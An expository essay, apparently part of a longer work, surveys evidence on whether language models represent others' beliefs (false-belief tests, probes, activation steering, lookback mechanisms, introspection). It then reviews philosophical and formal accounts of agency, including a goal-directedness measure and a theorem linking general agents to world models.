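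The evidence from real text is less clear. In 2017 Alec Radford and others trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that predicted whether a review was favourable with 92 per cent accuracy. Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. But a unit that only tracked the tone of the words might do much the same. Another experiment used questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. A model answered about 38 per cent of them truthfully after an ordinary prompt, 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20 per cent after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the questions, so the model could already produce some of the true answers, and the kind of speaker suggested by the prompt affected whether it did.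 Andreas himself says that such findings cover only small parts of a person's state of mind.

### Where will Maxi look for the chocolate?

A clearer test needs someone whose belief differs from the facts. In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a story like this one. Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in the blue cupboard, and Maxi goes out to play. While he is away, his mother uses some of the chocolate and puts the rest in the green cupboard. Where will Maxi look for the chocolate when he comes home?

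He will look in the blue cupboard because he doesn't know that the chocolate has moved. None of the three- to four-year-olds in the study answered correctly, but 57 per cent of those aged four to six did, and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine.

A program that always reported where the chocolate really is would fail the test by answering "green". But a program could give the correct answer, "blue", without representing anything about Maxi. It could always name the first place in the story, or it could recognise the type of story and recall the usual answer. The second strategy is a serious possibility for language models because the test and its solution appear all over the internet. To rule out both strategies, researchers can add a version in which Maxi watches through the window as his mother moves the chocolate. The right answer is then "green", but both strategies still give "blue".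 A system that tracks what Maxi has seen should get both versions right.

### Passing the test and failing its variations

Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that language models could pass tests of this kind, and suggested that theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of their training. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks to prevent the models from relying on memory. Some tasks followed the pattern of Maxi's story, and others involved a container whose contents did not match its label. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, a result that *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) compares with the performance of six-year-old children.

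A model can recognise a familiar plot even when the wording is new. In one of the tasks, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes that it contains chocolate. If the bag is transparent, she can see the popcorn and has no false belief. Tomer Ullman made small changes like this one to remove the false belief, and GPT-3.5 often still answered as if the character were mistaken. He wrote only eight variations, based on two of the forty tasks, according to a reply to him in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). That is too few to show how often the model would fail, but enough to show that passing the original test was poor evidence of a theory of mind. The failures don't prove that the model lacks one, because a model might understand beliefs and still overlook that people can see into a transparent bag.

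In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at understanding false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. On *ToMBench* (2024), a collection of 2,860 new questions in English and Chinese, GPT-4 scored 75.3 per cent overall against 86.1 per cent for people, but it still beat people on the false-belief questions. False-belief tests are the best known in the field, so this is what we would expect if familiarity helped the model.

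Later tests have been harder. One method, ExploreToM, automatically searches for stories that models get wrong. GPT-4o and a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored only slightly better than chance on these stories. Further training on such stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points, so these models could learn to do better at the task. Van Duijn and colleagues also cite work from 2026 in which models still applied false-belief reasoning to stories where the character knows the truth, much as Ullman found in 2023.

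Writing out more reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. Gong and others reported in 2026 that the accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini tended to fall as their reasoning grew longer. Models did better with a more structured method, in which they propose several hypotheses about what a character is thinking and reweigh them as the character acts. Models using this method outperformed o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on several tests, with shorter reasoning.

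Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that leading models now match people on the standard written tests, but that results on tests designed to make models fail contradict the strong claim that theory of mind emerges in them spontaneously. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the failure rates are probably out of date.

### Noor's milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for a character's belief inside a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. Each version is followed by a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". The researchers trained one set of probes to tell whether the statement was true, and another to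 tell whether Noor would think it true. They applied both sets to the model's attention heads, the units within each layer that carry out attention in parallel.

Many heads carried information about whether the statement was true. The probes could learn nothing about Noor's view from most heads, but they predicted it with over 80 per cent accuracy from a group in the middle layers. Noor's view and the truth differ only when she misses the swap, so activations that track her view have to combine what happened with whether she saw it. Zhu and colleagues also found that the words that most affected these activations were those describing the character's aims and first actions, the event that changed the situation, and whether she noticed it.

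The researchers then altered the activations while the model answered two-option questions. Unaltered, Mistral was right 95 per cent of the time when the character knew the truth, but only 33 per cent of the time when she did not, which is worse than guessing. It tended to give what was actually true as her belief. Pushing the activations in the direction for "true according to her, but actually false" raised accuracy to 66 per cent when she did not know the truth and lowered it to 85 per cent when she did. The share of stories the model got right in both versions rose from 31 to 58 per cent. Pushing in a random direction had almost no effect.

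The same edit worked less well in DeepSeek-7B, another small model. Accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47 to 74 per cent, but accuracy on true beliefs fell from 73 to 63 per cent, and the share of stories with both answers right rose only from 37 to 38 per cent. The edit seems mainly to have made this model more likely to treat characters as mistaken. The result for Mistral is better evidence that a model can use a representation of someone else's belief.

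Such representations may not be very stable. Bortoletto and colleagues found that changing the prompt has little effect on a model's representation of the facts of a story, but even changes that should make no difference alter its representation of a character's beliefs. The belief representations were more reliable in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similar separate representations in a model that takes video as well as text.

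### Looking up what someone has seen

Probes can find a belief without showing how the model worked it out. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the steps, mainly in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. In a typical story, Bob fills one opaque container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person could not know.

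The model marks each character, container and drink by order of appearance. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for "second character", "second container" and "second drink" together. When a question mentions Carla and her container, their marks reach the final position in the text. Attention then finds the earlier position with matching marks and retrieves the mark for "second drink". Another lookup uses that mark to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each lookup a *lookback*.

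The researchers tested this account by copying activations from one story to another. In the second story, Carla came first and the drinks were new, so the right answer was "tea". When they copied the activations at the final position from late layers of the second story into the original, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, because the word itself had already reached that position. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, the answer changed to "beer", which was wrong for both stories. At that stage the activations encoded only "first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer. This result is hard to explain unless the model looks up the answer by its place in the order.

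Some stories also include a sentence saying whether one character can observe the other. If Carla can see what Bob does, a further lookup adds information about Bob's actions to what the model treats Carla as knowing. When the researchers copied the activations for that sentence from a story where Carla could see Bob to one where she couldn't, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. They could not determine exactly what information the lookup retrieves.

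The first two lookups would work just as well for a question about who poured what, so they look like general record-keeping that the model also uses for beliefs. The lookup for what a character can see is more specific to minds, because it makes her knowledge depend on her view of events. But a character who saw nothing in these stories is only ignorant, not mistaken like Maxi. Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism in Zhu and colleagues' collection of stories, which includes false beliefs. The main experiments used only stories that the model already answered correctly, so they don't show why models fail on others.

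### Stating a belief and acting on it

For a functionalist, knowing what someone else believes should do more than supply the answer to a question about it. It should affect what one expects her to do and how one acts towards her. Zhu and colleagues' tests measured the first of these effects. They asked several models either what a character believed or what she would do next, without mentioning her belief in the second case. These are the scores for characters with false beliefs, where guessing would give 0.50:

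| Model | What does she believe? | What will she do? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Claude | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Claude 2 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.69 | 0.19 |

All four models scored at least 0.95 on the action question when the character knew the truth. The low scores in the last column therefore mean that three of the models usually predicted that characters would act on facts they did not know, even though the same models generally identified the characters' beliefs correctly. The gap is much smaller for GPT-4, the strongest of the four, so it may shrink as models improve. But *SimpleToM* (2024), which used everyday stories, still found a "jarring gap" between stating beliefs and applying them in the leading models of its time.

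Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict others' behaviour, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. For example, a model might correctly predict that its opponent in rock-paper-scissors will always play rock but keep playing scissors, where a person would switch to paper. In simple games with very simple partners, Riemer and colleagues found that a model could be good at either ability while being poor at the other.

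Akata and colleagues found a similar gap when GPT-4 played a game in which two players gain by choosing the same option but prefer different ones. People usually learn to take turns. GPT-4 could predict a partner's alternating choices when asked, but it kept choosing its own preferred option. When the researchers had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it coordinated much better. This suggests that GPT-4 had the relevant information but did not use it unless prompted.

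Players in the card game Hanabi can see each other's cards but not their own, so it is hard to play well without reasoning about a partner's beliefs. The best language agent in one study, built on GPT-4 Turbo, reached only about half the maximum score, even with explicit steps for reasoning about its partner. Without those steps, its score fell sharply. Programs trained specially for the game scored nearly perfectly with familiar partners but much worse with new ones, and the language agents handled new partners better. In Overcooked, a cooking game in which all players can see the whole kitchen, the language agents matched or beat such programs.

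A model might be unable to track beliefs in these games, or it might be able to but not do so unprompted. It might also represent its partner's beliefs without using those representations to choose its moves. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that a model may use what it has learned about minds only when the context looks like a theory-of-mind problem. To settle the matter, they propose altering a model's representations of its partner's beliefs during a game like Hanabi and seeing whether its moves change. They know of no one who has done this.

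### Characters, users and the model itself

The evidence is strongest for characters in stories. Zhu and colleagues describe their other set of probes, which track whether a statement is true, as reading the model's *own* belief. But Noor and her pitcher are fictional, so these probes may only have found the facts of the story. Andreas goes further, arguing that if a model learns from people who contradict one another, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to have a belief about any particular question, and that only the agents it represents in a given context have beliefs. That is plausible for a base model, but it fits less well with the finding of von Klinski and colleagues that a post-trained model keeps some record of what it says by default even while it plays a character.

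A user's messages are also text by someone with beliefs and aims, so Andreas's argument implies that a model should form some representation of the user. This would often help it answer well. For example, a tourist who asks how to get from Sydney airport to the national parliament probably thinks the parliament is in Sydney, and a good reply depends on noticing her mistake. The evidence from the Amazon reviews is relevant because it concerns a writer rather than a character, but whether a reviewer liked her trousers is much simpler to represent than a user's false belief. The experiments on stories show that some models can represent false beliefs, but they don't show that models represent the false beliefs of their users.

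A model may also represent facts about itself. It might have read a description of its own design, just as a person can learn about her liver from a textbook. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, distinguishes knowing such facts from introspection, which would give a model access to its own states that does not depend on what it learned in training or can read in the conversation.

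Binder and colleagues tested for introspection by training a model to predict how it would behave in hypothetical situations. It predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that it had information about itself that the records didn't contain. In another experiment, researchers altered a model's activations by adding a pattern associated with writing in capital letters, then asked whether it noticed anything unusual. It sometimes reported something loud or intense. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. If that result is typical, a model produces much of what it says about itself the same way it produces what it says about a character, by inferring what such a speaker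 would say.

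## What does a system need in order to be an agent?

A language model can represent a character's goals without having any goals itself, so we need a standard for agency before we can call it an agent. Proposed standards vary widely in strictness. In engineering, an agent is often anything that senses its environment and acts on it, which includes an automatic door. In 2004 the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defined an agent even more broadly, as any system that initiates a change in its surroundings, and accepted that this definition does not distinguish a person from an earthquake. Van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that "agent" would then be no more informative than "cause" or "force". A useful account should at least distinguish what someone does from what happens to her.

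### Actions and their causes

The standard account goes back to Donald Davidson, who argued in 1963 that actions are behaviour caused by the agent's beliefs and desires. A woman fills the kettle because she wants tea and believes that she needs boiling water to make it. Her belief and desire cause her movements and also show why those movements seem worthwhile to her. Butterfill's *Two kinds of purposive action* describes the usual contrast between actions and mere responses, which associations can explain. We can explain why she flinches when the kettle whistles without mentioning anything she wants. Many versions of the account add intentions, because someone who wants both tea and coffee has to settle on one before she acts.

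A belief and a desire can give someone a reason to do something, and cause them to do it, without their doing it intentionally. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and believes that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire cause him to drop the man, but he does not do it intentionally. The account therefore requires beliefs and desires to cause the behaviour "in the right way", and philosophers still disagree about what that way is.

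*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) uses a test that helps with some of these cases. A mental state is the *difference-making cause* of an action if the person would not have performed the action without that state, and would still have performed it with that state in similar circumstances. An intention to vote "yes" passes when it makes a committee member raise her arm. The climber's desire probably fails, because on another day the same desire might not have shaken him. But a climber whose nerves always failed him would pass, so the test doesn't fully explain what it means for a mental state to cause an action in the right way.

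On the standard account, a machine is an agent if it has states that play the roles of belief and desire and together produce its behaviour. Researchers could look for such states much as they looked for a representation of the board in Othello-GPT. They would alter a supposed desire and check whether the system then pursued something else while its beliefs stayed the same.

### When the explanation works

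Dennett thinks a system has beliefs and desires as long as we can successfully predict its behaviour from the intentional stance, so he sees no need to search for inner causes. List worries that this makes agency seem to depend on the observer. He keeps Dennett's test but treats successful prediction as *evidence* of agency, just as a driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes her able to. The evidence is stronger if we can't adequately explain the system in any other way.

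The difference matters for Blockhead because, on List's version, we could stop counting it as an agent after looking inside and finding only stored replies.

List argues that ascribing beliefs and desires can be *indispensable* even if a complete physical description would in principle predict everything a system does, because the physical details are too fine-grained to make a good explanation. Many slightly different patterns of neural activity would have led the committee member to raise her arm, but her vote varies with her intention, so the intention made the difference rather than the exact pattern. The same could be true of a machine whose behaviour varied systematically with its goals but not with any single low-level feature. It isn't true of a simple thermostat, because we can explain all its behaviour by a metal strip that bends as the room cools.

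Many people would say that a computer program is just a mechanism, even if it's useful to talk as if it had goals. In reply, List argues that a correct description at one level doesn't make a description at another level false. People are biological mechanisms too, but few people would conclude that voters have no preferences. This rebuts one argument against machine agency, but it doesn't show that any particular machine has goals.

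List also thinks that intentional explanations presuppose choice. If we explain a vote by the voter's preferences, we assume she could have voted for any of several parties and compared them in light of what she wanted. So if we have good reason to explain a machine's behaviour this way, we also have good reason to think it chooses between options. This is a step in his argument that AI systems could have free will even if their algorithms are deterministic.

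### Outputs that pay off later

Patrick Butlin's account depends more on how a system learns. Suppose a company trains a program to answer customers' messages. If the program guesses what is wrong, it solves 30 per cent of problems immediately. If it asks for an order number first, it solves 90 per cent, but only after the customer replies. A program rewarded for each reply separately will learn to guess, while one rewarded for the outcome of the whole conversation can learn to ask. Asking has *instrumental value*, meaning it is worth doing for what it makes possible later.

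Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses the difference between supervised and reinforcement learning to defend engineers' practice of calling only some trained systems agents. In supervised learning, a system learns to produce better outputs for individual inputs, such as the right labels for photographs. In reinforcement learning, it learns from rewards over whole episodes, and learns to exploit the effects of its outputs on its later inputs. Fred Dretske's criterion for agency required only that a system learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. Both kinds of system meet it, but Butlin thinks that only those trained by reinforcement learning are agents.

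*Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides, presents the criterion from his later work. An entity is an agent if and only if it can produce outputs that we may explain by its sensitivity to instrumental value. To be sensitive to it, the entity must change in response to information about its goals, so that it becomes more likely to achieve them over several steps. A single lucky change doesn't count, and neither does success that depends entirely on what the designers knew. A chess program that evaluates positions only by hand-written rules therefore seems to fail, even if it looks twenty moves ahead, while one that has learned to evaluate them from the results of its own games passes.

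Butlin also distinguishes minimal agency from acting for reasons. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he argues that a system can reasonably count as acting for reasons if it uses a model of its environment to work out where its actions would lead before choosing one.

Even agency of this kind may not involve desire. In an example by the philosopher Warren Quinn, Radioman turns on every radio he can. An inner state combines with his beliefs to make him do this, but he sees nothing good in it and it is unconnected to anything else he cares about, so he seems to have no reason to do it.

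Butlin therefore adds two conditions for desire. First, choosing an action that doesn't serve the system's objectives must count as a failure of the process that selects its actions. Second, the system must acquire and revise its goals in ways that tend to make them fit together, as people do when frustration makes them give up one of two incompatible ambitions. So a system whose designers had permanently fixed its goals could be an agent by Butlin's criterion but have no desires.

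### Purposes that hold together

Coherence may matter for agency itself as well as for desire. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that accounts of goal-directedness based on real internal representations usually leave this out. Accounts based on behaviour already require some coherence. If a robot repeatedly carried boxes into a room and then straight out again, its behaviour would give us no grounds for saying that it wanted the room full. But the robot might have one internal state that represented a full room as a goal and another that represented an empty room as a goal, and the conflict between them would not stop either from representing its goal.

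Shea gives the example of someone at a buffet who wants to eat a lot but also wants to keep her friends' respect. She has to weigh these goals in a fairly stable way. If she kept filling her plate and then putting the food back, she would satisfy neither desire, however well she calculated at each moment. Shea concludes that agents characteristically have mechanisms that keep their representations consistent and their behaviour unified. He treats the sophistication of these mechanisms as one dimension of agency and the sophistication with which a system pursues its goals as another.

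Systems need such mechanisms more as they get better at choosing and controlling their behaviour, because one action can then undermine another in more ways. Shea accepts that people are often incoherent, so he requires only *some* unity of purpose. To show that a machine meets this requirement, an engineer would have to identify something in its design or training that makes it trade off its goals in much the same way each time.

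### Degrees and thresholds

If agency has several dimensions, we may not need to sort everything into agents and non-agents. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung gives each system a profile on five dimensions. *Goal-directedness* is the tendency to seek out and maintain certain states in many situations. *Autonomy* is the ability to start acting without being prompted and, at higher levels, to rely more on learning than on built-in knowledge. *Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. *Planning* involves making decisions that depend on one another over time. *Intentionality* means acting for reasons, which Dung thinks may require the ability to reflect on those reasons and endorse or reject them.

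On this account, one system can have more agency than another in some respects and less in others. It has more agency overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, lacks efficacy but scores high on everything else.

Dung does require an agent to have some goal-directedness. Following Dennett, he holds that a system meets this minimum if ascribing goals to it helps us predict, understand or control it. Bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid harmful stimuli. A pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't seek out or maintain any state, and saying that it aims to get its sums right explains nothing further. A robot that moved at random wouldn't qualify either, even if it had a considerable effect on its surroundings.

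Dung also distinguishes *goal-directed* from *habitual* control, which psychologists can tell apart in animals. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unpleasant to it, and then let it press the lever again without delivering any food. A rat that uses a representation of the food's value should immediately press less often, while a rat with only a habit should continue because it has learned that pressing is worthwhile. Dung objects that what Butlin calls acting for reasons is just goal-directed control, whereas philosophers have usually required more. They seem to disagree mainly about how to use the phrase, since both think forward search is an important capacity.

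Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They see little agency in a motion-sensitive light switch, but they would attribute some to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room and checks whether the floor is dusty, and to a sponge larva that swims towards light and finds somewhere to settle on a reef.

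Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, defend a stricter threshold because deciding that something is an agent changes how we treat it. For example, when we learn that a cat likes pushing things off tables, we stop leaving mugs there. If AI systems were agents like us, we might trust them with responsibilities, but if they are only agent-like, we should keep safeguards in place. This is a reason to be cautious about trusting AI systems, though a system might be an agent and still not deserve trust.

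Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil hold that an agent's actions *and goals* always depend on three factors: its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can interact with its environment), and the environment itself. The agent's actions and goals must in turn change these factors.

This does not require an agent to be alive or conscious. It is up to a cat whether it scratches the sofa, though not whether it sheds hair. It isn't up to a Mars rover whether or how it explores, because people have decided that. Single-celled organisms also fail, since the way they react to light seems to depend on their kind and not on individual experience. Dung nevertheless counts them as minimal agents, as do enactivists, who connect agency with the way living things maintain themselves.

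Suppose a thermostat learns when a family likes the house warm. Its history affects when it turns on the heating, but the general aim of keeping the family comfortable still comes from the manufacturer. For that reason, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's account seems not to count it as an agent. But a cat didn't learn to want food either, so it is hard to decide how much of a goal must come from experience.

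### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, quantify Dennett's idea by measuring how much better we can predict a system's choices if we suppose that it pursues a certain goal than if we suppose that it chooses at random. In their example, cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The goal is a utility function *U*, which is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

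They call the measure maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

MEG(π, *U*) = max over π′ in Π(*U*) of E[ Σ ( log π′(*D* | Pa(*D*)) − log (1 / |dom(*D*)|) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, which gives the probability that it chooses each option in each situation. *D* is a decision, Pa(*D*) is what the decision depends on (in this example, the position of the cheese), and |dom(*D*)| is the number of options. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

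Π(*U*) is a set of model policies to compare with the system's actual policy. For each average utility the system could achieve, the set contains the most random policy that achieves it. Because the set covers every level of competence, a clumsy agent can still count as goal-directed. Using the most random policies avoids assuming anything about the system's behaviour beyond how well it does. The formula picks the model policy that best predicts the system's choices.

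For a single decision, each model policy gives an option a probability proportional to e raised to the power of β times its expected utility, where a higher β means that utility has more influence on the choice. For the mouse:

probability of going towards the cheese = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

This equals 0.8 when β = log 2, because then e^β is 2 and e^−β is 0.5, and 2/2.5 = 0.8. This model policy is the best predictor of the mouse, and its average log probability is:

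0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess between two options has a log probability of log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse therefore scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that chose at random would score zero. A mouse that always turned left would also score zero for this goal. We could predict its movements perfectly, but supposing that it wanted the cheese would not help us do so. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure doesn't distinguish between consistently pursuing an outcome and consistently avoiding it.

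A system always scores zero if its decisions cannot affect the outcome. The score is also lower when a goal is easy to achieve. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in a small grid world, the best policy scored lower because more ways of behaving would have succeeded anyway.

The main weakness is that the score depends on which outcomes researchers choose to measure. If a system's "goal" can be to produce exactly the outputs it does produce, then any system that always responds to the same input in the same way gets the maximum score, even a wind-up toy. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals in terms of outcomes other than the system's own actions. But a low score may then mean only that researchers didn't measure the outcome the system was pursuing.

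The score also reflects only the situations in which the system made its choices. If the cheese were always yellow, a mouse that pursued yellow things would score the same as one that pursued cheese. Testing both mice with white cheese would show the difference. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining a system's internal mechanisms might reveal its goals more reliably, if researchers could do it well enough.

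### Where does the agent end?

Abel and colleagues (2025) make a more general claim about such choices in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and argue that any measurement of it is relative to a *reference frame*, a set of prior commitments about how to describe the system. They think agency requires four properties, each of which depends on such a commitment. One is individuality, which depends on where we decide the system ends. A thermostat might be just the dial and the switch, or it might include the boiler. Another is being the source of an action, which depends on the causes we include. If we include the person who set the dial, the thermostat may look like her tool.

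Abel and colleagues call these commitments arbitrary, which seems too strong. Two plausible descriptions can lead to different verdicts without being equally good, and List's approach suggests choosing the one that explains more. A measurement can also depend on a frame of reference without being a matter of opinion. For example, a train's speed depends on what we measure it against, but its speed relative to the ground is a fact.

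For language models, the boundary of the agent could be drawn around the network, the character or the whole loop. List argues that if an AI system has free will, it belongs to the whole system that makes the choices, not to the computer that runs it. He likewise ascribes human free will to the person rather than her brain.

### A thermostat, a chess program and a person

The table applies the main accounts to a simple thermostat, a chess program and an ordinary adult. Like DeepMind's AlphaZero, the chess program learned by playing against itself and searches ahead before it moves.

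| Test | Thermostat | Chess program | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires cause its behaviour in the right way | No | Only if its evaluations of positions count as such states | Yes |
| Ascribing goals is useful or indispensable for explaining it | Of little use, since the mechanism is simple | Useful, and perhaps indispensable | Yes |
| Sensitivity to instrumental value explains its outputs | No, because it doesn't learn | Yes | Yes |
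| Mechanisms keep its goals coherent | None, though it has only one goal | Few, since it only has to win | Yes, imperfectly |
| Profile on the five dimensions | Minimal at most | Plans well, but has little efficacy and doesn't reflect on its reasons | High on all five |
| History, repertoire and environment shape its actions and goals | No | They shape its moves but not its goal | Yes |
| Goal-directedness score | Up to 0.69 nats per on-or-off decision, for room temperature | Up to 3.4 nats for a choice among 30 moves, for winning | Depends on the goal measured |

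A reliable thermostat can score as high per decision as a mouse that always finds the cheese, because both always choose the better of two options. A high score therefore doesn't show that a system has the inner states the standard account requires. The scores in the bottom row can't be used to rank the three systems either, because the maximum score rises with the number of options.

The accounts differ most on the chess program. It is an agent by Butlin's criterion, because it has learned to choose moves for their effect on the rest of the game, but not by van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's, because its experience never changes what it is trying to achieve. Both sides could agree about how the program works and still disagree about whether an agent must be able to form new goals. The person passes every test, but this doesn't favour any of the accounts, because most of them were modelled on people.

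### Which accounts can a functionalist accept?

A functionalist can accept the standard account if she can define belief, desire and the "right way" of causing behaviour in terms of causal relations. Shea's coherence mechanisms fit her view because he defines them by what they do. The dimensional accounts also fit. Dung argues that an account of agency should leave open what a system is made of and where it came from. Chai and Railton call their seven capacities a connected "functional kind". *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes a single essential capacity, the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. A chess program that searches ahead seems to have this ability, and a thermostat doesn't.

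A functionalist can also accept that agency depends at least partly on a frame of reference, because nobody can list a system's inputs and outputs without first deciding where the system ends. But she cannot accept a purely behavioural *definition* of agency, because Blockhead could satisfy it despite having the wrong internal organisation. She must therefore reject Dennett's definition, but she can still accept successful explanation as evidence of agency, as List does, and can treat MacDermott and colleagues' measure as evidence too.

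Accounts of agency that refer to a system's history are harder to reconcile with functionalism, for the same reason as theories that make a representation's content depend on past training. If an agent's own past learning must explain its choices, a trained chess program is an agent but an exact copy of it isn't. A functionalist could treat the copy as inheriting the original's history, or could modify Butlin's criterion to require only a present ability to learn or to work out which actions will be useful later.

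A functionalist may find it easier to accept Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's requirement that an agent have an *accessible* history, since a copy could carry the same record of the past and use it in the same way. But they also want an agent's behaviour to be authentic, and so not the product of outside manipulation. A functionalist could require this only by counting a goal's origin as part of the goal's functional role.

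## Does modelling an agent make a system an agent?

A system can model a world well without preferring any outcome in it. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random legal games keeps track of the board, but nothing suggests that it is trying to win. The moves in its training games were chosen at random from the legal ones, so the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability, however good or bad the move is. Supposing that the network is trying to win doesn't help us predict its moves, so its goal-directedness towards winning should be about zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure.

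The version trained on championship games is a harder case. It learned from people trying to win, so it should favour strong moves, and we could probably predict it better by supposing that it wants to win. If the same training had used games between people trying to lose, the network would have learned to favour losing moves. That doesn't prove it has no goal, since people's goals also depend on their upbringing. Language models resemble this version more than the other, because people write with purposes, and a model that predicts their words well will often produce words that serve those purposes.

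### From capable agents to world models

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The proof assumes agency, so it doesn't show that having a world model makes a system an agent. By a world model they mean an estimate, for each state and action, of how likely each next state is. This is more than the record of the current state that probes found in Othello-GPT.

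The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and probabilities that don't change over time. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. Someone gives it a goal, which is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to repair a machine step by step or else find an engineer and alert her. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For depths greater than 1, its choices then determine an estimate *P̂* of each true probability *P*, with an error of at most:

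|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose an action works 80 per cent of the time, and the agent's chance of success is always at least 96 per cent of the best possible. If the agent can handle goals of depth 50, the error in its model is at most about 0.08, and at depth 1,000 it is at most about 0.02. Even with only half the best possible chance of success, the error at depth 1,000 would be at most about 0.03, so an agent needs an accurate model to pursue very long goals at all well.

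The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pressing a button sometimes opens a door, and we want to know how often the agent expects this to happen. We ask it to press the button ten times and let it choose between two goals: the door opens at most *r* times, or it opens more than *r* times. The agent can't affect whether the button works, so it should choose whichever goal is more likely. Richens and colleagues show how to tell from its actions which goal it has chosen.

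If the button works 70 per cent of the time, the chance of more than six openings is 0.65, and the chance of more than seven is 0.38. A perfect agent will therefore choose "more than *r*" when *r* is 6 or less, and "at most *r*" when *r* is 7 or more. We can infer from this switch that the button's true success rate is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 presses, the range would be about one percentage point wide. An imperfect agent may switch at slightly the wrong point, which makes the estimate less precise. Repeating the procedure for every state and action gives the whole model.

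Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models still had low average error. The result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because they can choose perfectly without their choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

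None of this lets us infer agency from a world model. A system could learn an accurate model and still achieve very little because it plans badly, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. It could also have no goals to plan for. Some AI safety researchers propose building systems that only make predictions, to avoid the dangers of agents. The theorem doesn't explain where an agent's goals come from, because the experimenter supplies them, and it doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. But a world model brings a system closer to agency. Given an accurate model and a well-defined goal, a planning program can work out what to do without further experience of the environment.

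### Simulators, role play and the chat game

The pseudonymous writer janus proposed in 2022 that a base model is a *simulator*. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes such a model as an engine that can produce a vast range of characters, such as a knowledgeable physician for one prompt and a paranoid conspiracy theorist for another. On this view, if anything is an agent, it is the character rather than the model, just as a games console that runs a story about a villain is not itself a villain. But characters may be too numerous and short-lived to count as individuals, so one could also conclude that there is no agent at all.

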